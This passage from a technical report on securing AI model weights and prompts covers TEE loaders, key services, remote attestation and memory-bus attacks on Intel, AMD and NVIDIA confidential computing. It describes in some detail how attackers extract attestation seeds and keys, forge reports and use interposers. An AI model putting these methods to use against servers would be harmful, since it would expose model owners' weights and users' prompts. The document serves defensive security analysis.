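2. The host starts the loader inside the TEE. The loader can communicate with the outside only through one predefined tunnel.
3. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one to the key service, together with signed proof of which program it is.
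4. The key service checks the proof, encrypts the data key with the loader's public key, and returns it. Only the loader can open it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers users' prompts.

The loader contains no secrets. Anyone may read its code, and the same loader can serve many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it small and rarely changed, since every extra library could give an attacker a way in. Users can encrypt their prompts so that only the loader can read them, or let the cloud company decrypt them when they arrive, which is simpler but lets the company read them.

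With current NVIDIA hardware, the weights are also decrypted in the confidential virtual machine before the driver encrypts them again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator holds the key and the CPU passes along weights it can't decrypt. Reading the CPU's memory would then not expose the weights.

Where the key service runs determines whom the owner has to trust. The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but it lets the company, and anyone who takes over the owner's account, decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner has to build it securely and check proofs correctly. If it runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes it hard to do. For very sensitive models, Pattern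 Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

None of this helps if the loader itself leaks, so the model's owner, the cloud company and the users should all be able to read its source code. They also need to know that the running program was built from that source, which they can't be sure of if another party builds it alone. The cleanest solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file, so each party can build its own copy and compare the results. The machines that build the loader need protection too, because malicious code inserted there would run where the weights are in plaintext.

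Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate the remaining risks by who can fix them. Systemic risks come with the components and include flaws in the CPU's isolation (including exposure to cold-boot attacks), flaws in the GPU's firmware, hardware altered before delivery, and advances in breaking the ciphers. The service's builder can install patches and follow news about these risks, and RAND recommends that at SL5 the owner employ specialists to look for unknown flaws.

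Introduced risks come from the builder's mistakes. If a loader can run in debug mode, an attacker can inspect it. If the key service still accepts a retired loader, an attacker can start the old version and exploit a bug that the builder has already fixed. A thief can also store stolen ciphertext until someone breaks the cipher or leaks the key.

### What it costs in speed

Jain and colleagues say most inference runs without confidential computing because it adds roughly 10–20% overhead. Two sets of measurements from 2026 suggest that the actual overhead depends heavily on the software.

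For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and ran two models with and without confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, used one server with eight B200s and changed only the confidential settings between runs.

| Hardware | Model and weights | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
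|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 7 billion | 10 requests a second | 15% fewer tokens a second; first token 22% later |
| One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17% fewer tokens a second; first token 28% later |
| One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | Unmodified serving software | 35–39% |
| One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | Patched serving software | Under 1% |
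| Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Tuned, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Tuned, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Two in-house models, 41 and about 43 billion | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, larger than the 15% and 17% in the table, because they divide the difference by the confidential speed. Their figures therefore give the extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same load. They also found that the larger model reached its ceiling at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it, so a test under light load can understate the slowdown. They recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity. Secure Boot was off on their machine, and they don't claim that the configuration was fully secure.

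Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown on Blackwell to communication with the GPU. The GPU calculated almost as fast in confidential mode as without it, but inference software sends it many small jobs, and each one has to cross the encrypted command channel. Sending a job took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 jobs for each step of text generation, confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole sequence of jobs once and let the GPU replay it, a step took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it.

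Encrypted traffic over NVLink is harder to avoid, and its overhead grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange. This is why encryption slows training more than answering prompts, and why eight GPUs lost more performance than four. Long prompts with short answers also have high overhead. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own Blackwell tests.

These results suggest that an operator who tunes the software can serve a large model confidentially with a slowdown of a few percent, which weakens the argument that protection is too slow. They don't show that Blackwell has inherently much lower overhead than Hopper, since the untuned B200 did worse than the H100.

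### The host as operator and as custodian

Some descriptions of confidential computing claim much stronger protection against people with physical access than the technical documents do. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. In a 2026 press release, NVIDIA wrote that hardware-level attestation ensures that its Vera Rubin system is tamper-proof.

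Asad and colleagues explain the vendors' position most clearly. The company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company's control of the software, but it relies on the company to keep the hardware secure. AMD does not promise that the design will stop attackers from probing the memory bus, disturbing the voltage or opening the chip.

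NVIDIA's exclusions are slightly different. It excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and counts interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory bus as basic ones that its design should defeat. But Intel or AMD provides the encryption on the CPU's memory bus, so NVIDIA's protection there depends on theirs. The section on the memory bus covers what happened when researchers attacked that encryption. RAND's recommendation for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, includes a TEE that protects against physical attacks, so a commercial TEE alone doesn't meet it.

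**In the developer's own data centre**, this division of trust suits the weights fairly well, because the developer owns both the model and the hardware. Confidential computing protects the weights from the developer's administrators and from intruders who have taken over an administrator's account. It gives less protection against a technician who can attach equipment to a running server. A user who wants to keep prompts from the developer has to trust the developer as custodian and also needs a way to check the loader.

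On rented cloud machines, the same company administers the server and has physical access to it, and the protection depends on which kind of access an attacker uses. A dishonest administrator working remotely gets only encrypted data. Vendors don't promise to stop an employee who attaches a probe to the hardware, or a government that orders the company to hand over a running server. The model's owner still gains a good deal of protection, because remote access is much easier to abuse than physical access and can be abused without leaving a device in a rack.

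**On a customer's premises**, the vendors' assumption fails for the weights because the customer has custody of the server and may try to steal them. Administrator rights don't reveal the weights, so the customer would have to attack the hardware. The customer's prompts are at less risk, since whoever looks after the machine also wants them kept private. The customer's remaining worry is the developer's software, which reads every prompt inside a TEE that the customer can't look into. For protecting the prompts, letting the customer audit the loader and cutting off its outside connections matter more than encrypting memory.

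## Remote attestation: proving which machine and software will receive the weights

Encrypted memory protects weights only once they have reached the right program on a genuine machine, and the owner sending them usually can't see either. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement identifying the hardware and the software it is running, which a remote party checks before trusting the machine. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference architecture from the internet standards body IETF, lists protecting a machine-learning model on a customer's device as one use and includes the customer among the possible attackers.

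With secure boot, the machine itself refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature. With attestation, the machine starts the software and reports its hash to a remote party, which withholds the key if the hash is wrong, much as a TPM withholds sealed data.

AMD also offers a combination of the two, which Asad and colleagues describe. The owner signs the expected hash in advance, and the processor aborts the launch if the virtual machine's image differs. This adds little protection for weights, since an unapproved image can't access them before the key arrives. But it saves work, because the owner can accept any image signed with its own key instead of keeping a list of every approved hash.

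### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the weights' owner runs a key service and wants to load a model onto a rented AMD server.

1. **Measurement.** While the host builds the confidential virtual machine, AMD's secure processor, the small separate processor that also manages the memory keys, hashes the initial memory page by page. Each step includes the previous result: new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of the page's contents ‖ its address ‖ its type ‖ its permissions). The final digest, which is called the measurement, depends on the order of the pages as well as their contents.
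2. **Challenge.** The owner sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Request.** The loader in the virtual machine passes the nonce and a hash of its newly made public key to the secure processor, in a 64-byte field reserved for the virtual machine's own data.
4. **Signature.** The secure processor writes a report of about a kilobyte, containing the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions, the chip's identifier and settings such as whether debugging is allowed. It signs the report with the chip's attestation key.
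5. **Certificate chain.** A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key for the processor family, which certifies this chip's attestation key at this firmware version.
6. **Release.** The owner checks the certificates, the signature and the contents of the report, then returns the model's decryption key, encrypted with the loader's public key.

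Leaving out any of the checks allows a different attack.

| What the owner fails to check | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Replay an old report, for instance from before a break-in |
| Measurement | Run their own program on a genuine AMD server and receive the key |
| Signature | Write the report by hand |
| Certificate chain | Sign the report with a key they made themselves |
| Hash of the public key | Forward an honest machine's report along with their own public key |
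| Minimum firmware version | Use a genuine server whose old firmware has a known flaw |
| Debug setting | Start the approved software in debug mode and read its memory |
| Revocation list | Keep using an attestation key that AMD has withdrawn |

The public key is easy to overlook because everything else about the forwarded report is genuine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a report establishes the properties of an environment, but something else must tie those properties to the endpoint receiving the data. The owner should also keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate. Asad and colleagues warn that an owner who downloads it for every check could receive a fake one from an attacker on the network.

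The nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the owner chose the number. The measurement in the report dates from the launch, which may have been weeks earlier. It covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel and start-up options, a small initial file system and the CPU's starting state. It doesn't cover disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads, so the loader must either be part of the initial image or be checked by something in it.

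The owner also has to know the correct measurement beforehand, which depends on the reproducible builds described in the previous section. One differing timestamp in a file is enough to make an unmodified loader fail the check.

### Binding the CPU's statement to the GPU's

A virtual machine with a valid report could still send the weights to a fake or altered GPU, so the GPU needs to attest as well. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU, and the GPU derives its attestation key from that secret and measurements of its firmware. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's report, which holds up to 64 measurements, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. It follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked. The driver supplies part of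 that chain and could be compromised, so the program replaces the root certificate with its own copy.

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two chips are working together. A malicious host might present a good virtual machine along with the report of a GPU in another server. One remedy is to include the program that checks the GPU in the CPU's measurement, so that an owner who recognises the measurement can also trust the program's result. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential server clusters, describes this as making the CPU the anchor for the whole machine.

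The other remedy places the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's signed statement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rents out computers belonging to strangers. Each machine obtains a signed GPU report and embeds it, with details of the machine, in the user-data field of the CPU's statement. That field has 64 bytes, so in practice it has to hold a hash. If anyone later swaps the GPU report, it will no longer match the hash that the CPU signed.

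Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for the combined result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026) defines an all-or-nothing rule. The owner releases secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the others. An optional field records the binding as "true", "false" or "unknown", and an owner should presumably treat "unknown" as "false".

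The draft assumes that the hardware stays fixed after set-up, so the host must not be able to add a GPU without a new attestation. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. The largest models are split across several GPUs that need to share data this way, so the July 2026 version does not suit them. The limitation comes from the draft's trust model, since Intel (2026) already offers combined attestation for several H100 or B200 GPUs.

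### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of faults. If the approved loader contains a backdoor, the hardware will measure it correctly and the owner will release the key. An attacker can also exploit the loader before or after the report. If the attack happens before, the loader might submit a public key that the attacker chose.

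Gu and colleagues found a more concrete example in their analysis of NVIDIA's system, which they first posted in 2025. They followed six routes by which data pass between the confidential virtual machine and an H100:

- The driver's commands to the GPU travel through shared memory with their contents encrypted but their headers and queue positions in plaintext. An attacker who controls the host can watch the pattern of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or skip some of them.
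- The signals that tell the driver when the GPU has finished wiping memory are unprotected, so the host could tamper with them.
- Large transfers of one kind take measurably longer than small ones, which leaks their size.
- Of about 4.2 million register addresses that the researchers read from the host, 1,042 still returned data in confidential mode, and NVIDIA publishes no account of what most of them do.

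Weights and prompts travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, and the researchers could not establish how well that route is protected. They did not extract any weights or prompts, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. A GPU with these weaknesses would still pass attestation, because the weaknesses come from the design and from software that NVIDIA approves.

Similarly, the signature shows only that the signer holds the attestation key, so a thief with a copy of the key can sign on any computer. Researchers have stolen such keys with an interposer, as the section on the memory bus explains. A report also does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to fill this gap, which the same section discusses.

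A genuine machine may still be unauthorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A model owner who accepts any genuine AMD chip would send the key to a thief's server if it ran the approved loader. The owner can avoid this by listing the permitted chip identifiers. But some cloud companies consider the identifier a privacy problem and use an alternative attestation key, supplied through AMD, whose certificate omits it. From reports signed with that key, the owner can tell that the chip is genuine but not which chip it is.

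### The Milan root secret

All of these checks depend on a secret fused into the chip. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* how to extract that secret using software alone from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) server processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

#### How the key follows the firmware version

AMD's earlier chips signed reports with a key that never changed. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge reports claiming any version. SEV-SNP instead derives a new key for each firmware version from a 256-bit root seed:

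seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = hash(seed(v))

Code fixed in the chip hashes the root seed 255 − v times to get the seed for firmware version v. It then locks the root seed and passes on only what that version needs. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware. Because a hash can't be run backwards, someone who breaks version 3 can calculate the seeds for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. The owner can therefore shut out attackers who have only old seeds by refusing old versions.

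#### The two attacks

The first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. Milan's signature check covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result, so an attacker who changes the decryption key changes the program without breaking the signature. The key's only protection relies on a secret shared by every Milan chip. Most wrong keys produce garbage, but the researchers needed to control only the first four bytes, enough for one jump instruction. Finding a suitable key takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes. The jump leads to the attacker's own code, which the chip had copied into memory, rejected for its bad signature and failed to erase.

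AMD had dealt with the underlying flaw in 2021 by raising the firmware version number. Anyone can still load the old firmware, because the faulty code is permanently built into the chip and Milan doesn't block a return to earlier versions. Until 2026, though, the hash chain limited an attacker who did this to the lowest version's seed.

The second attack, BadFuse, bypasses the hash chain. AMD blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to them. In one method, the attacker burns the hash of their own public key into an undocumented field, after which the chip accepts firmware they have signed. The attacker labels this firmware version 255, and the seed for version 255 is the root seed.

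The other method recovers the seed one bit at a time. The attacker sets one fuse to 1, restarts the server and checks whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole seed, but the chip no longer holds it because every fuse has been set to 1. The chip has error checks that could have stopped this, but AMD had left them switched off.

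Neither method requires opening the server. An administrator with control of the host can rewrite the firmware through the server's remote-management chip. In 2021 another team had reached the seeds by disturbing the processor's voltage, but that requires physical access. The vendors promise protection against malicious administrators, but not against attackers with physical access.

#### Which guarantees fall

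An attacker who obtains the root seed of one AMD chip can calculate that chip's attestation key for every firmware version, including future ones, without AMD's own root key. The attacker can then sign reports on an ordinary computer and fill in any measurement, firmware version, debug setting, nonce and public key. These reports pass the owner's checks, so the owner sends the model's decryption key to the attacker, who never has to break memory encryption. Users who check a report before sending prompts can be deceived in the same way.

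The seed does not directly decrypt a running virtual machine's memory, because the memory key is random. But an attacker can run altered firmware on the secure processor, which manages those keys, and use a forged report to hide the change. The keys that cloud companies load through AMD probably don't help, since the same versioned key protects them on their way to the chip.

Normally a customer can check the attestation report to see whether a machine has a security update. After a separate flaw in 2025, AMD told customers that a confidential virtual machine could verify the fix this way. This works only if no one but an updated chip can produce the new version's signature. Someone with the root seed can calculate the same signing key as the updated chip, and AMD's certificate for that key is genuine. The customer therefore cannot tell from the report whether it came from a patched machine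 or was forged.

#### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on BadFuse, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw already disclosed. AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that was mitigated in 2021 and is impossible on firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards, but doesn't mention the root seed.

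Newer firmware doesn't protect a model owner, even though AMD is right that a server kept on it does not run MilanLaunchy. The attacker chooses the firmware and can reinstall the old version, extract the seed and update again. The 2021 mitigation limited attackers to old keys, and BadFuse removes that limit. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the seed's fuses, concern the chip's hardware and fixed code, which an update can't replace.

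If the owner of the weights accepts any genuine Milan chip, an attacker needs only one, which could be second-hand. A list of permitted chips limits the threat to people who control those machines or once did. The list is useful in the developer's own data centre, less useful on rented machines, and of little use on a customer's premises, where the likely thief owns the listed chip.

An owner can also refuse to send weights to Milan processors, since AMD certifies each processor family separately. AMD's next two generations check the decrypted firmware against a signed hash, which blocks the first attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second attack only on Milan.

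## Attacks on the memory bus

The Milan attack reached a signing key through firmware. A thief can also look for keys on the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the CPU and its memory modules. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt data on the bus. Since autumn 2025, however, researchers have shown that someone who attaches a small circuit board to the bus and controls the server's software can extract keys from fully updated machines, then pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one.

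### Deterministic memory encryption

Server processors encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that also takes in the address of the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, value)

Including the address makes equal values at different addresses look different when encrypted. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls such encryption deterministic.

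Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address and writes 0, 1, 1, 0 there in turn. Someone recording the wires sees four scrambled blocks: A, B, B, A. They can't decrypt A or B, but they know that the first and last answers are equal and that the middle two are equal. If they also know that the program always starts with 0, they know all four answers. (AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the pattern appears only if the other bytes in the block stay the same.)

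A counter that goes up with every write would hide the pattern:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, value)

The same four writes now give A, B, C, D. The processor needs the right counter to decrypt a block, so it stores one for every block. To detect tampering, it also stores an integrity tag, a short number calculated from the data, the counter and a secret key. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old counter and tag, so the processor protects the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top never leaves the chip. This guarantees freshness, meaning that the data the processor reads are the data it last wrote.

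Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a TEE that protects part of one program instead of a whole virtual machine, gave these guarantees on PCs. They add a lot of overhead. With an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for each 64-byte block, the bookkeeping would take up a quarter as much space as the data, and the processor would have to fetch some of it on many reads. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, attributes the move to deterministic encryption on servers to Intel's aim of raising the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB, which is far too little for a large language model, to 1 TB.

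### What interposers have extracted

The interposers in these attacks sit between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one also alters it. Current servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

| Attack | Interposer | Machines | Reported cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Passive, DDR4 | Intel servers with SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
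| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Active, DDR4 | Intel servers with SGX, AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; also broke SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Passive, DDR5 | Intel 5th-generation Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Active, DDR5 | Intel servers with TDX or SGX, AMD servers with SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Memory of an Intel confidential virtual machine; forged Intel attestation |

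In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand equipment that was too slow to record the memory traffic until they slowed the traffic down. They recorded ciphertexts and built a dictionary matching them with plaintexts, a method that works for data that can take only a few values. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the machine's attestation key takes 45 minutes.

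A cryptographic key has too many possible values for a dictionary, but a signing program uses its key a few bits at a time. The program first fills a table with one precomputed result for each value those bits could have, then goes through the key and picks the result for each group of bits. Programmers write this code so that its timing reveals nothing about the key. But each result it picks still passes through memory, where the attacker can match its ciphertext to a dictionary entry and learn a few more bits of the key. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching only one signing operation.

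Battering RAM's interposer instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor lets them use. The same group did this in 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that needed $10 of equipment according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer passes this check by behaving normally until the server has started. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, warned that an attacker with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

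TEE.fail showed that DDR5 memory, which cloud companies use in their newest servers, is also vulnerable. Its equipment cost much less than the estimate in an earlier study, which had put the price of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, partly to steer the target data to the one memory module with an interposer, but whoever runs the server already has that control.

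Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. With it they could certify their own signing keys and forge any report on any computer. The machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", so an owner who requires the latest firmware would have accepted the forgeries.

The result for AMD was narrower. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, whereas AMD's secure processor signs SEV-SNP reports itself, and the researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key. They did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine, even on AMD's newest chips, which hide ciphertext only from the hypervisor. A loader's private key is a similar target, and whoever holds it can decrypt the model's decryption key when the owner sends it.

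The team also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million that keeps one master key inside SGX on every participating machine. They took a private key from a single machine, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read everything on the network. Similarly, if a model owner gives the same decryption key to a thousand servers, that key is only as safe as the least protected server.

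### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

Chuang and colleagues obtained the most important result for AI by combining the stolen Intel key with a GPU. They attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines.

1. They signed a false Intel report, which stated that approved software was running in a genuine TDX virtual machine.
2. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own.
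3. They ran the work without any TEE protection. The applications were a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat front end for a language model.

The GPU's report was genuine, so the researchers did not need to steal a key from NVIDIA. But a report from the CPU has to establish that the GPU belongs to the machine and that a trustworthy program checked it (see the section on remote attestation). Anyone with the stolen key can forge that CPU report. If an owner releases a model's decryption key based on this check, the thief can decrypt the weights on an ordinary machine. Users who rely on the same check would also send their prompts to that machine.

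None of these attacks read weights out of a running GPU's HBM. The interposers sat between the CPU and its memory modules, and HBM has no socket to put one in. A thief with a forged report doesn't need to read HBM, because the owner supplies the key. From a server that has already loaded its model, a thief gets only what passes through CPU memory.

The weights pass through CPU memory during loading, but a dictionary of known ciphertexts is of little use there. Each 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Some risk remains. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from ciphertext patterns. The danger is probably greatest when the CPU runs the model and reuses the same memory for intermediate results thousands of times.

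### Dropped writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the missing freshness guarantee with an interposer that makes a memory module ignore a write without the processor noticing. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor continues with stale data. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, so it can't be detected by the memory slowdown that the earlier passive attacks required. Someone needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software, but it requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware.

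On Intel servers, trusted firmware manages the tables that record which memory belongs to which confidential virtual machine. When the firmware clears space for a new table, the DDRop attack drops the writes that clear it, so data the attacker left there earlier becomes the table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then access any address in memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two attacks. In the first, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original data. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. The virtual machine kept running and its attestation status did not change. On a GPU server, the copied memory would include users' prompts and the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. In the second, they started their own virtual machine, running software of their choice, and overwrote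 its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report for the false measurement, without the attackers having to steal a key.

After Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity tag to memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would protect other customers' virtual machines from DDRop but would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own machine. AMD systems are also vulnerable to DDRop, although SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited.

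The team has published the board design and the attack code. The parts cost less than the $1,000 budget of the weakest attacker on RAND's scale. That attacker would probably lack the skill to use them, but the published design reduces the skill required.

### The vendors' replies and their critics

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its server memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks. It had already written in 2021 that the encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Besides recommending the integrity mode, it advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and noted that owners can show which machines they control. In its notice on *TEE.fail*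 (2025), Intel added the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but did not change its position.

*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) includes AMD's statement that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

Critics say customers have been led to expect more. Goodin (2025) wrote in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the interposer attacks raise questions about exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that use TEEs. De Meulemeester and colleagues respond to the objection that DDRop needs physical access by arguing that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues similarly argue that many applications adopt server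 TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Intel (2026) adds to the confusion by advertising "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" in its annual security report.

The vendors' documents do support them on what they promised, but the vendors respond differently to attacks that fall within their stated limits. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's servers that needs no physical access. It corrupts the routing of memory traffic inside the processor while the server starts, which lets a malicious host read confidential virtual machines and forge their reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD acknowledged the flaw, gave it a CVE number and listed firmware updates. A customer would suffer the same loss if the data leaked through an interposer,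 but that would not count as a flaw in the product.

The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept because protection against software attacks isn't yet firm. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way to corrupt the same internal routing, with the same consequences. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes a further attack, Skyfall, that reads data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware.

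### Who is right in each of the three cases

The vendors' position is reasonable for weights in the developer's own data centre, because the developer guards the building and an attacker needs both a person at the rack and control of the server's software. As with the Milan attack, this holds only if the developer rejects reports from processors other than its own.

The critics have the better case on rented machines. Cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from themselves, but they control the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and physical access to the machines. A single dishonest technician would still have trouble, because that person may not control the software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list more worrying routes, including insiders with rack access, tampering during delivery, and a government that compels the company to give access. Apart from flaws like Fabricked,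 confidential computing protects a renter from remote administrators, but not from the cloud company as a whole.

A threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out the main threat to weights deployed on a customer's premises. The customer can install an interposer, controls all the software outside the TEE, and doesn't have to get past any guards.

Ordinary PCs are weaker still. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes "Download More RAM", an attack by researchers at Birmingham and Durham. Memory modules carry a small chip that the PC reads to find their capacity, and some manufacturers leave this chip unprotected. A script can rewrite its data so that two addresses lead to the same memory, much as Battering RAM does with hardware. This opened Windows' protected enclaves to an attacker with administrator rights,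 which customers have on their own PCs.

Some PCs don't encrypt their memory. Jacobs reports in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs* that a 2026 firmware update stopped memory encryption from working on consumer Ryzen processors. The motherboard maker MSI said AMD had told it that only the PRO series supports the feature. A model on a PC without memory encryption is open to a cold-boot attack, which doesn't require an interposer.

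### Remedies in the hardware

Randomised encryption with integrity and freshness would stop the dictionary attacks, the replays and the dropped writes. It requires new processors, because Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption circuit through an update. The new design would have to protect a terabyte without the overhead that limited the old one to 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this, and Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

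In the meantime, software can help a little by mixing a random number into each sensitive value before writing it, so that equal values no longer look equal. The Hacker News (2025) reported that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive, and that there was no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory. Randomising values would hide them from a passive interposer but wouldn't restore a write that DDRop has dropped.

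Another approach is to put the memory inside the processor's package, as GPU makers do with HBM. The wires are then too small and too well buried for an attacker to tap with a cheap circuit board. However, the operator can't add more memory or replace a faulty module, and the capacity is smaller than a server's memory sockets can offer. Moving the memory into the package also doesn't encrypt its contents.

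Researchers are also working on memory modules that do some of the cryptography themselves. In *YAVIN* (2026), a design for devices that compute inside their memory, the processor and the module share cryptographic state and authenticate what they send each other over an untrusted bus. This approach would require new memory modules and processors, and the user would have to trust the memory's manufacturer.

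### Vouching for who holds the machine

An attacker needs physical access to the server to use an interposer. Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, therefore extends attestation with proof of which organisation manages the machine.

When the organisation installs a server, it reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the chipmaker has signed, and issues its own certificate for that identifier. A model owner then carries out the usual attestation and compares the identifier in the verified evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. If a thief forwards a report from a server at home, the comparison fails because that server has a different identifier. A stolen attestation key doesn't help either, since the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a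 server.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. That added 36% to the time of an ordinary TDX check that runs locally and 4.5% to the time of an SGX check that contacts a Microsoft service. Several other schemes have the same aim.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's loaded endorsement key | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only; apparently closed to other organisations |
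| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
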